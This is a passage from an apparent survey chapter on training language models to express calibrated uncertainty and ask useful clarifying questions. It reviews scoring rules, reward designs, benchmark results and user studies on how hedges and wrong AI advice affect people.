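The first term on the right depends only on how hard the question is. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase the loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

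Easy questions do the most to discourage blanket hedging. Compared with reporting honest confidence, always saying 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the model's expected penalty on answers that are right 60% of the time, but 0.2025 on answers that are right 95% of the time. A developer who trains only on hard questions therefore gives the model little reason to avoid blanket hedging.

Calibration error can miss the problem. Suppose half the questions come from each column, so that the model is right 77.5% of the time overall. If it states 0.775 for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which answers to trust. The Brier score is worse for this constant figure (0.174) than for stated confidence that matches the model's accuracy in each column (0.144).

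### Why correctness must count too

If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could do best by giving an answer it knows to be wrong. When the user first reports that his laptop keeps shutting down, blaming the battery with an honest confidence of 0.5 brings an average penalty of 0.25, while blaming the colour of the case with a confidence of 0 brings no penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for a correct answer. With $o$ as the outcome, the reward is

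$$R = o - (q-o)^2.$$

An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which is 0.25 for the battery, 0.09 for overheating and 0 for the colour of the case. Damani and colleagues prove that the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with its true probability. This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, and under it the honest battery answer would earn about −0.19, while the deliberate mistake would still earn 0.

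They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares their method with ordinary training for correctness. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

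| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model's AUROC rose well above 0.5, which shows that it wasn't just hedging every answer. On the other tasks, its stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such a reward gives the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers must check it on questions the model hasn't seen. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier-based reward and adds the model's stated confidence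 in its reasoning.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it with this reward. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. All of these methods need questions whose answers software can check, and questions that call for everyday advice often have no such answer.

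### What readers take a hedge to mean

Calculating a Brier score requires a numerical probability, but chatbots mostly express doubt in words. Researchers usually convert these words into probabilities by asking people what probability each phrase suggests and averaging their answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) extends this to whole sentences. It gives several language models a list of phrases that people have rated, asks each model to rate how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100 based only on its wording, and combines the scores.

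A perfectly calibrated model can still mislead readers who take its words to mean a different probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a model uses the word for an event with a 42% chance and the reader takes it to mean 89%, the expected Brier score of the reader's belief worsens from 0.24 to 0.46.

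People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the event it describes is common or serious. In one study, people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally prevalent. Speakers also use these phrases to be polite, and may say "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" when they are certain that the reader did.

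Numbers are clearer than words, but readers can still misunderstand them. People often read 52% as more precise than 50%, so a model that states 52% may seem to have calculated it. Some readers also have trouble with percentages. A best guess labelled with both a word and a rough number, such as "probably the battery, about 90%", can reduce both kinds of misunderstanding.

Commercial models do not yet use either form reliably. Ulmer and colleagues tested five and found calibration errors of up to 44%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, although an accurate estimate may matter most then.

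### Training a model to judge its own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to match their stated confidence to their intrinsic confidence, measured by how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked again. They sampled 20 more replies and had another model check whether each one supported, contradicted or didn't address a given sentence. An irrelevant reply counts as half a contradiction, so if 14 replies support the sentence, 2 don't address it and 4 contradict it, its intrinsic confidence is 0.75.

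They first use supervised fine-tuning on 1,800 examples to teach the model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence. They then train it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Dey and colleagues also used, on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people and works. The model writes 32 replies to each question. The reward combines faithfulness (the match between stated and intrinsic confidence) with correctness, calibration against the facts, and the required format. Training reinforces each reply according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of the 32.

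The new element is metacognitive feedback, where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The model reads each of its own replies and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well the stated confidences match its true confidence. The training software compares this prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the actual share of sentences where the two differ by less than 0.1. It then computes

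$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

The software multiplies the faithfulness part of a reply's advantage by $1+Z$ only if the reply is more faithful than the group's average. Suppose three of a reply's four sentences pass, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a much worse prediction of 0.25 still gives 1.75.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also used the model's self-assessments to choose training questions. For each question in a larger pool, the model rated how well its wording matched its confidence, and the researchers kept the thousand questions with the highest ratings and the thousand with the lowest. With Qwen3-8B, this selection gave better faithfulness than a random one (0.83 against 0.76) and far higher accuracy (57% against 23%).

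Their measure of faithfulness, cMFG\*, refines an older score, which is 1 minus the average gap between stated and intrinsic confidence, with every level of intrinsic confidence weighted equally. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows averages over ten sets of questions. The Brier scores here compare intrinsic confidence, not stated confidence, with correctness.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
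|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The headline claim is that metacognitive feedback improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen3-8B, where standard training left faithfulness slightly below its original level. For Llama, the improvement was 9%, and the Brier score got worse. Both trained models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which were given a special prompt to help them express their uncertainty in words.

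A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaced the numbers with suitable hedges, and faithfulness stayed almost the same at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human raters compared the results with those of *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which uses supervised fine-tuning on hedged answers. They judged the rewritten text more natural in 98% of comparisons and more helpful in 95%. Because the rewriting is separate, a developer can change the hedging style without retraining the model.

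The experiments leave it unclear how much the self-judgement itself contributes, because the main comparison removes the whole multiplier, which also gives faithfulness extra weight even when the self-judgement is poor. The claim that training on PopQA alone generalises to other tasks also needs qualifying, since the initial fine-tuning used 200 questions from each of the ten test tasks, with intrinsic confidence as the target.

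The score could also be too high for models that hedge everything. Under the older formula, a model that always states 0.5 gets 0.75 if its intrinsic confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and cMFG\* probably shares this weakness. The trained models scored above 0.75, and on PopQA their stated confidence followed their intrinsic confidence across the whole range, so they were not simply hedging everything.

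A more basic limitation is that a model can be consistently wrong. Huang and colleagues found that about two thirds of confident errors recurred when they sampled more answers, and a perfectly faithful model would state many of those errors firmly. The rewards for correctness and factual calibration only partly counteract this. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests used short answers in English.

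### Hedges help only when they fall on errors

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how hedges affect readers. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it out of 24 similar ones. They showed 210 participants a series of GPT-4.1's moves and asked whether they would accept each one or intervene. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the messages, and most could not see the board.

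| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the chosen piece helped considerably, even though it contained no hedge, because participants could compare it with the instruction.

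Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to place hedges only on errors, marking 36 wrong moves, about half of the total. With these hedges, participants judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. No real assistant could place hedges this way, since it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

The realistic version used the model's own uncertainty. In a separate query, GPT-4.1 assigned a probability to each piece, and a hedge appeared when these probabilities were spread widely enough. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

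The misplaced hedges made participants doubt good moves. Participants accepted those 13 correct moves 87% of the time when the moves had a description but no hedge, and 49% of the time with the hedge. Poelitz and colleagues report this drop without a significance test. Acceptance of the wrong moves that were left unhedged rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Participants may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but the rise could also be due to chance.

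The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it tended to fix on a single candidate. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's probabilities became only slightly more spread out. It often switched its first choice to a look-alike and remained almost as confident. Better-worded hedges cannot correct this, because the model gives the alternatives too little probability in the first place.

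These participants judged recordings, and their choices had no effect on what happened next. The AI was also wrong unusually often. An assistant that is usually right gives many more correct answers that a misplaced hedge could lead people to doubt, so imprecise hedging could do more harm in ordinary use.

### How wrong advice affects people's own doubt

An overconfident answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. IBM's news site, IBM Think, reported this finding from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the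 researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with access to it. A replication with stored replies, which ruled out technical failures, found 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of all questions correctly, against 9.2% for people with access to it, so the AI must have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

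Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones made them more careful but did not remove the effect. In the third design of the larger experiments, people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and could decline at no cost. The AI's advice appeared automatically. People declined 39% of the questions without the AI and 7% with it. When the payments were the same but people chose whether to consult the AI and saw a reminder before every question, they declined 41% without access to it and 8% with access. Based on the published averages, people with access to the AI lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

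The AI's advice was almost always wrong by design, so these results do not show what happens with a mostly reliable assistant. The experiments also did not include wrong advice from a person or a website, so we cannot tell whether the effect is specific to AI advice. IBM Think points out that they did not test uncertainty labels either. A well-placed hedge might have preserved people's doubt, but nobody has shown this for these questions.

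### Checks for blanket hedging

A developer can start by testing the trained model on easy questions, which the original model answers correctly almost every time. If training has worked, the model still answers them firmly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports that two versions of its fine-tuned model lost the most faithfulness on questions where the model had high confidence, because they understated that confidence.

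The developer should also compare hedging on right and wrong answers before and after training. Suppose training raised the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence* from 24.7% to 90% for wrong answers and from 11.1% to 80% for right ones. More errors would be hedged, but the share of hedged answers that were wrong would fall from 64% to 47%, making a hedge a weaker sign of error. AUROC gives a similar comparison for numerical confidence.

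An automated audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) looks for areas where more than 33% of a model's replies to contested questions contain no hedging words. A model that hedges everything would pass, so the developer also needs to count hedges on settled questions, where they should be rare.

The most direct way to check whether stated confidence follows the evidence is to change the evidence and keep the rest of the conversation the same. The paired laptop dialogues differ in only one fact, so the model's stated confidence should change with that fact. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* handled missing evidence poorly. When they answered a question that left out what it referred to, they were wrong 52% of the time, but only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

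## Rewarding questions that gather useful evidence

A well-calibrated model that is 50% sure the battery is at fault will report that confidence accurately, but this doesn't stop the user's laptop from shutting down. Only the user can supply the missing fact. Developers can train a model to ask for such facts by rewarding each question for what it contributes to the rest of the conversation.

A question looks unhelpful when judged alone, because it contains no answer and the user has to make some effort to reply. In the earlier example of the car that wouldn't start, a rater who sees only the first exchange prefers the immediate diagnosis, but one who also sees the user's reply and the diagnosis that follows prefers the question.

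### Measuring what a question is expected to reveal

One way to score a question is by how much it reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For beliefs $b$ that give each hypothesis $h$ a probability $b(h)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(b) = -\sum_h b(h)\log_2 b(h).$$

It is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards:

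$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,H(b_y),$$

where $b_y$ stands for the beliefs after reply $y$.

The laptop user's first message leaves 1.49 bits of uncertainty. If the model asks whether the shutdowns also happen on mains power, a "yes" leaves 1.34 bits and a "no" leaves 0.57. The two replies are equally likely, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

A question can gain bits of information without improving the decision. Suppose the laptop's maker buys batteries from two suppliers in equal numbers, and the developer lists a faulty battery from each as a separate hypothesis. Asking for the name printed on the battery would yield 0.50 bits, nearly as much as asking about mains power. But the repair is the same for both suppliers, so the expected loss would stay at 50, whereas asking about mains power lowers it to 28. A reward based only on bits would be almost the same for both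 questions. Developers can avoid this by grouping hypotheses that call for the same action, or by rewarding the final answer instead.

### Labelling replies by simulated future turns

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) rewards the final answer. It starts from factual questions for which human annotators found several acceptable answers, often because the wording is ambiguous. "Football", for example, means different sports to different people. Each acceptable answer represents one simulated user who expects it.

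For every question, the model being trained drafts six clarifying questions, and a companion model gives one direct answer. Another model plays each user in turn and replies to each clarifying question in a way that fits the answer that user expects. An answering model reads the reply and gives a final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer. These scores determine which response is preferred in each pair used for DPO.

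Suppose three users make the same request but expect three different answers. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. A question that lets the model satisfy two of them scores 2/3 and is preferred. If the question is so vague that the model still gives everyone the same answer as before, it also scores 1/3. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

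The table gives F1 scores on the AmbigQA test set. A model's F1 score is higher when it finds more of the expected answers and gives fewer wrong ones. The models in the last three rows always ask a question first.

| Training | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, labels from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
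| DPO, labels from simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods ranked the same candidate questions and only the labels differed. The ordinary reward model learned from preferences over single replies. Using labels that took the next exchange into account added 4 to 6 points.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had earlier also judged questions by their effect on later replies. In *STaR-GATE*, they repeatedly fine-tuned a model on questions that made a good final response more probable. After two rounds, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Zhang, Knox and Choi tried scoring questions by the probability of the expected answers, but with all three models this did worse than checking the answers themselves.

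Part of the improvement may come from the simulated users, who know the answer, unlike a real person asking a factual question. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can still hint at it. On questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with the best questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as evidence that clarifying questions help even with unambiguous requests, but hints from the simulated user could produce the same rise.

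They also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The method taught the models to ask better questions, but it taught Llama 2 little about when to ask them. Llama 2 learned to answer directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3. It scored 23.4 when the researchers kept that percentage but chose at random which questions it answered directly. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

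### Contrasting asking with answering

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) puts the choice between asking and answering into the preference pair itself. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Start with conversations in which each assistant turn has the label "clarify" or "answer". The original turn becomes the better reply, and Gemini Ultra writes a worse one that takes the opposite action. If the assistant asked which year the user meant, the worse reply guesses the year.
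2. During training, let the model write a fresh reply to the same conversation. If it takes the wrong action, its reply replaces the worse one in the pair.
3. If the model takes the right action, continue the conversation with a simulated user until the model answers. A correct answer makes the whole exchange the better side of the pair, and an incorrect one makes it the worse side.
4. Update the model with the DPO loss and repeat with the next batch.

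The fresh replies matter because a model learns little from DPO when the rejected reply is one it would never have written. In *Learning to clarify*, a Google Research post, Chen and Sun (2025) suggest that the prepared replies may be too unlike the model's own, whereas a fresh reply is likely under the model because it is sampled from it.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities from a table that covered two years. The model trained with SFT gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with ACT asked which year, learned that the user meant 2018, and gave the right figure.

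In the table, the timing score averages performance on turns that call for a question and turns that call for an answer, so a model can't do well by always answering. The other score measures the answers given after a clarifying question. "Ordinary DPO" used pairs in which Gemini Ultra wrote the better reply and the smaller Gemini Pro wrote the worse one, regardless of whether each reply asked a question or gave an answer.

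| Training | Timing, 50 conversations | Answers after asking | Timing, 250 conversations | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

ACT's lead in timing over SFT shrank from 13 points to under 3 as the training set grew, so the method is most useful when training conversations are scarce. With 50 conversations, the timing score was 74.8 when fresh replies were removed from ACT. With fresh replies but no simulated continuation, it was 81.4, almost as good as the full method, but the score for answers after asking fell from 57.2 to 50.1. Most of the improvement in timing therefore came from contrasting actions and sampling fresh replies, while simulating the continuation mainly helped the model use what it learned by asking.

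The results were less clear on Abg-CoQA, which tests reading comprehension. ACT always produced the best answers of the three training methods, but SFT had a slightly better timing score with 100 conversations. Chen and colleagues assume that their datasets correctly label when a question is needed. They acknowledge that crowdsourced conversations are often noisy, and a model trained on noisy labels could learn to ask unnecessary questions.

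### Removing details from real requests

Factual questions and financial tables have few possible meanings. Most requests to a chatbot are more open, and the user may never have said what he wants. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark built from such requests.

The researchers began with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. Filtering left 4,930 that were complete enough to stand alone. Language models listed the goals and details in each request, on average 1.36 goals and 4.63 details, and human checkers agreed well with these lists. The researchers then removed information in two stages. For example, one original request was for a summary of an article in five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications. The "intent-vague" version replaces the request for a summary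 with a request to "work on" the article, but keeps the bullet points and the focus. The "fully vague" version is just "Help me work on this article".

Because the researchers know what they removed, they can check whether a model recovers it. A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing item only if the model asks about it. The conversation lasts up to ten turns. The benchmark records how often the model's first reply is a question, how many missing items it recovers per turn, and how well the final answer covers the full request. The coverage score, an F1 score from 0 to 1, falls if the answer leaves something out or assumes something the user didn't want.

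Current models rarely asked questions about fully vague requests. GPT-5.4 did so 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. However, the benchmark counts every direct answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is too strict under the ask-or-answer rule. For example, someone who asks for five bullet points about an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, and a good assistant could just write one.

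### Training on a graph of dialogue states

Zhang, Bao and colleagues developed DialogGRPO to train models on these requests. It runs all its simulated conversations before training starts and stores them as a graph. Each node is a dialogue state, defined by which pieces of information the assistant has so far.

At each node, GLM-5.1, a strong model, proposes several questions. It is given the list of missing items, which makes useful questions easier to find. The simulated user replies to each question, and each question that recovers a missing item leads to a new node. If two conversations recover the same items in a different order, their nodes merge to avoid exploring the same situation twice. A branch ends when no items are missing, when a language model judges that the assistant has enough information for a satisfactory answer, or when the conversation reaches a length limit.

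Each question then gets a reward with an immediate part and a later part. Write $e$ for the question, $|\Delta_e|$ for the number of new items it recovers, and $\delta$ for a cap on that number. The software samples $K$ ways the conversation could continue, and continuation $k$ takes $L_k$ more turns and ends with coverage $F_k$. The reward is

$$R(e) = \alpha\min(|\Delta_e|, \delta) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k - \lambda L_k\big).$$

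Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the immediate part, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra turn. A question that recovers nothing gets the average later reward of its node minus $\lambda$, because it wastes a turn.

The software compares each question only with the others at the same node. It subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the question's advantage $\hat A_e$. The advantage sets the question's weight, $w_e = \exp(\hat A_e/\beta)$. For a node with $n$ questions, training maximises

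$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e \log \pi_\theta(y_e \mid x),$$

averaged over all nodes. Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_e$ the wording of question $e$. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal.

Suppose three questions have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their advantages are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so with $\beta = 1$, their weights are 3.4, 1 and 0.29. The best question counts almost twelve times as much as the worst. But every weight is positive, so the objective is weighted supervised fine-tuning, and the model still learns to write GLM-5.1's questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues understate this copying when they say their method does not work by copying the stronger model.

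They trained Qwen3.5-27B and compared the result with several alternatives, including a prompt that encouraged questions, SFT on the highest-reward conversations in the graph, and Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT), which simulates possible conversations before choosing a question. The test used 250 requests, each in three versions.

| Method | Asks, complete | Asks, intent-vague | Asks, fully vague | Coverage, complete | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague |
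|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Prompt | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| UoT | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The prompt made the model ask more often about all kinds of requests, and slightly more often about complete requests than about intent-vague ones. Both trained models could distinguish the two. Most of that ability was already present after SFT, and DialogGRPO added a few points. DialogGRPO also recovered more missing items per turn on fully vague requests, 0.87 compared with 0.80 for SFT and 0.38 for the prompt.

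Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the model's restraint in asking questions about complete requests to the comparison within each node. That explanation is doubtful, since the SFT model was nearly as restrained without any such comparison. Subtracting the average also hides whether all the questions at a node are poor, because the best of them still gets a high weight.

On complete requests, the trained model hardly ever asked questions, yet its coverage was 0.16 higher than the untrained model's, so training must also have changed how it writes answers. That change alone could explain the 0.15 rise on intent-vague requests. Only the 0.29 rise on fully vague requests is large enough to suggest that the questions themselves made a substantial difference.

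Removing one part of the reward at a time showed that gathering information quickly and answering well are different goals. Without the later reward, the model recovered almost as many items per turn on fully vague requests (0.84), but coverage fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Without the immediate reward, it recovered 0.85 items per turn and coverage was 0.66. A question can therefore bring in a new fact without improving the answer much, as the question about the battery's supplier would.

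The behavior carried over only partly to other tests. After training, Qwen asked a clarifying question instead of answering directly on 16.3% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model trained the same way did so on 34.4%.

### Rewarding replies that point to the right answer

Expected information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty as progress, even if the model becomes more certain of something false. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) avoids this with CIGAsk, which measures whether the user's reply made the *correct* answer more likely.

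CIGAsk compares the conversation with a counterfactual version that leaves out the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model gives the correct answer $y^*$ a probability in each, and the gain is

$$\text{CIG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without reply}).$$

If the reply to a question raises the model's probability for the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is 1.10 nats. The training software multiplies this by 0.3 and adds it to the reward for the question. A reply that lowers the probability makes the reward negative. The calculation needs the correct answer, so it works only in training.

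Freezing the copy keeps the standard constant. When Li and colleagues let the changing model score its own questions, it scored 0.359 on answers given after asking, compared with 0.768 when the frozen copy scored the questions.

This reward can improve only the questions the model already asks, so CIGAsk adds a second reward for deciding correctly when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus beyond the reward for a correct answer.

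Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, starting from a version fine-tuned on dialogues with clarifying questions. The table shows the results of removing each reward.

| Rewards used besides the final answer | Overall F1 | F1 after asking | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Counterfactual gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
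| Timing bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The counterfactual reward made the questions more useful, but the timing bonus had a much larger effect on how often the model asked them. Without the timing bonus, the share of questions that failed outright was about twice as high. Sometimes the model wrote both the question and the user's reply, or restated the request without asking anything.

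Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so asking for clarification on 26% of the clear ones would make roughly three in five of the model's questions unnecessary. In 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. The F1 score doesn't account for the user time these unnecessary questions take. The same model asked much less often on ordinary trivia questions, at rates of 5.6% and 9.4% on two test sets.

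### Working out the best question at answer time

A model can also calculate the value of a question during the conversation, as in the procedure by Dong and colleagues. This requires no fine-tuning but does require a list of hypotheses.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) keeps a probability for each hypothesis on a list. A language model proposes three questions and estimates how likely each reply would be under each hypothesis. The software simulates the conversation two steps ahead, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the probabilities when the real reply arrives. It stops when one hypothesis's probability exceeds 80% or the conversation reaches its length limit.

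With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the success rate in Twenty Questions from 57.7% to 82.9%. In a set of murder mysteries with five suspects each, the rate rose from 27.6% to 46.0%. UoT, tested for comparison, reached 60.4% in Twenty Questions and 29.0% in the murder mysteries.

UoT's main weakness is a kind of premature closure, because it rules out a hypothesis completely after one contrary answer, even if the user misunderstood the question. CA-BED treats every answer as possibly unreliable. If two hypotheses are equally likely and the reply fits only one, the other falls to 23% instead of zero, so later evidence can raise it again. When Arnould and colleagues made UoT treat answers this way and let it stop at 80%, its success rate in Twenty Questions rose to 90.1%, higher than CA-BED's, but conversations lengthened from about 7 turns to 13. In the murder mysteries, the modified version reached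 only 33.0%.

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) retrieves medical or legal documents and handles partial evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among them. For example, if the laptop also shuts down on mains power, the evidence points to overheating or a software fault, but may not favour either one. Ordinary probabilities would have to split that belief between the two. *INFOGATHERER* chooses questions that first break up such groups and then separate the remaining hypotheses. Contradictory evidence increases the amount of belief marked as ignorance. If no hypothesis is convincing enough by the turn limit, the system abstains. On medical and legal exam questions, it reportedly beat strong alternatives with fewer turns.

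Both systems need the correct hypothesis to be on their list. Exam questions come with answer options, and a murder mystery has a set of suspects. But a user with a faulty laptop doesn't provide a list of possible faults, and "Help me work on this article" has no natural list of meanings. Arnould and colleagues suggest that a language model could draw up the list at the start and revise it later. If the model leaves out the real fault, though, careful calculation will only make it more confident in a wrong one.

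Fine-tuned models can answer without a list and without simulating several conversations for every question. But training them requires known answers, ambiguity labels or hidden details, and they produce no explicit reason for choosing a question.

### Failures after a good question

A model that gets the right fact from the user may still not use it properly. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC with supervised fine-tuning and scored the decision to ask separately from the final answer. Before training, both models answered nearly every ambiguous request directly. Afterwards, Llama asked for clarification on 68% of these requests and Qwen on 71%. When they asked, Llama's final answer was correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%. Together, these rates mean that Llama asked and then answered correctly on 19% of ambiguous requests,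 and Qwen on 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that interpreting the user's reply is the main difficulty, but their measure also includes cases where the model asked about the wrong thing. In those cases the simulated user replied "irrelevant", and the model got no new information. The results show that learning to ask was much easier than reaching the right answer, but they don't show how many errors came from poor questions and how many from mishandled replies. Adding reasoning traces to the training data didn't solve the problem and sometimes made performance worse.

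An old hypothesis can also continue to shape the answer after the user has corrected it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in a polished, optimistic style. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the optimistic tone and the vague technical details.

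Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks. When the clarifying information came first, Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks and Flash in 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first, Pro's rate fell to 42.8% and Flash's to 45.7%, although the models ended up with equivalent information. Traces of the rejected interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, probably because an early assumption about a program affects many of its parts.

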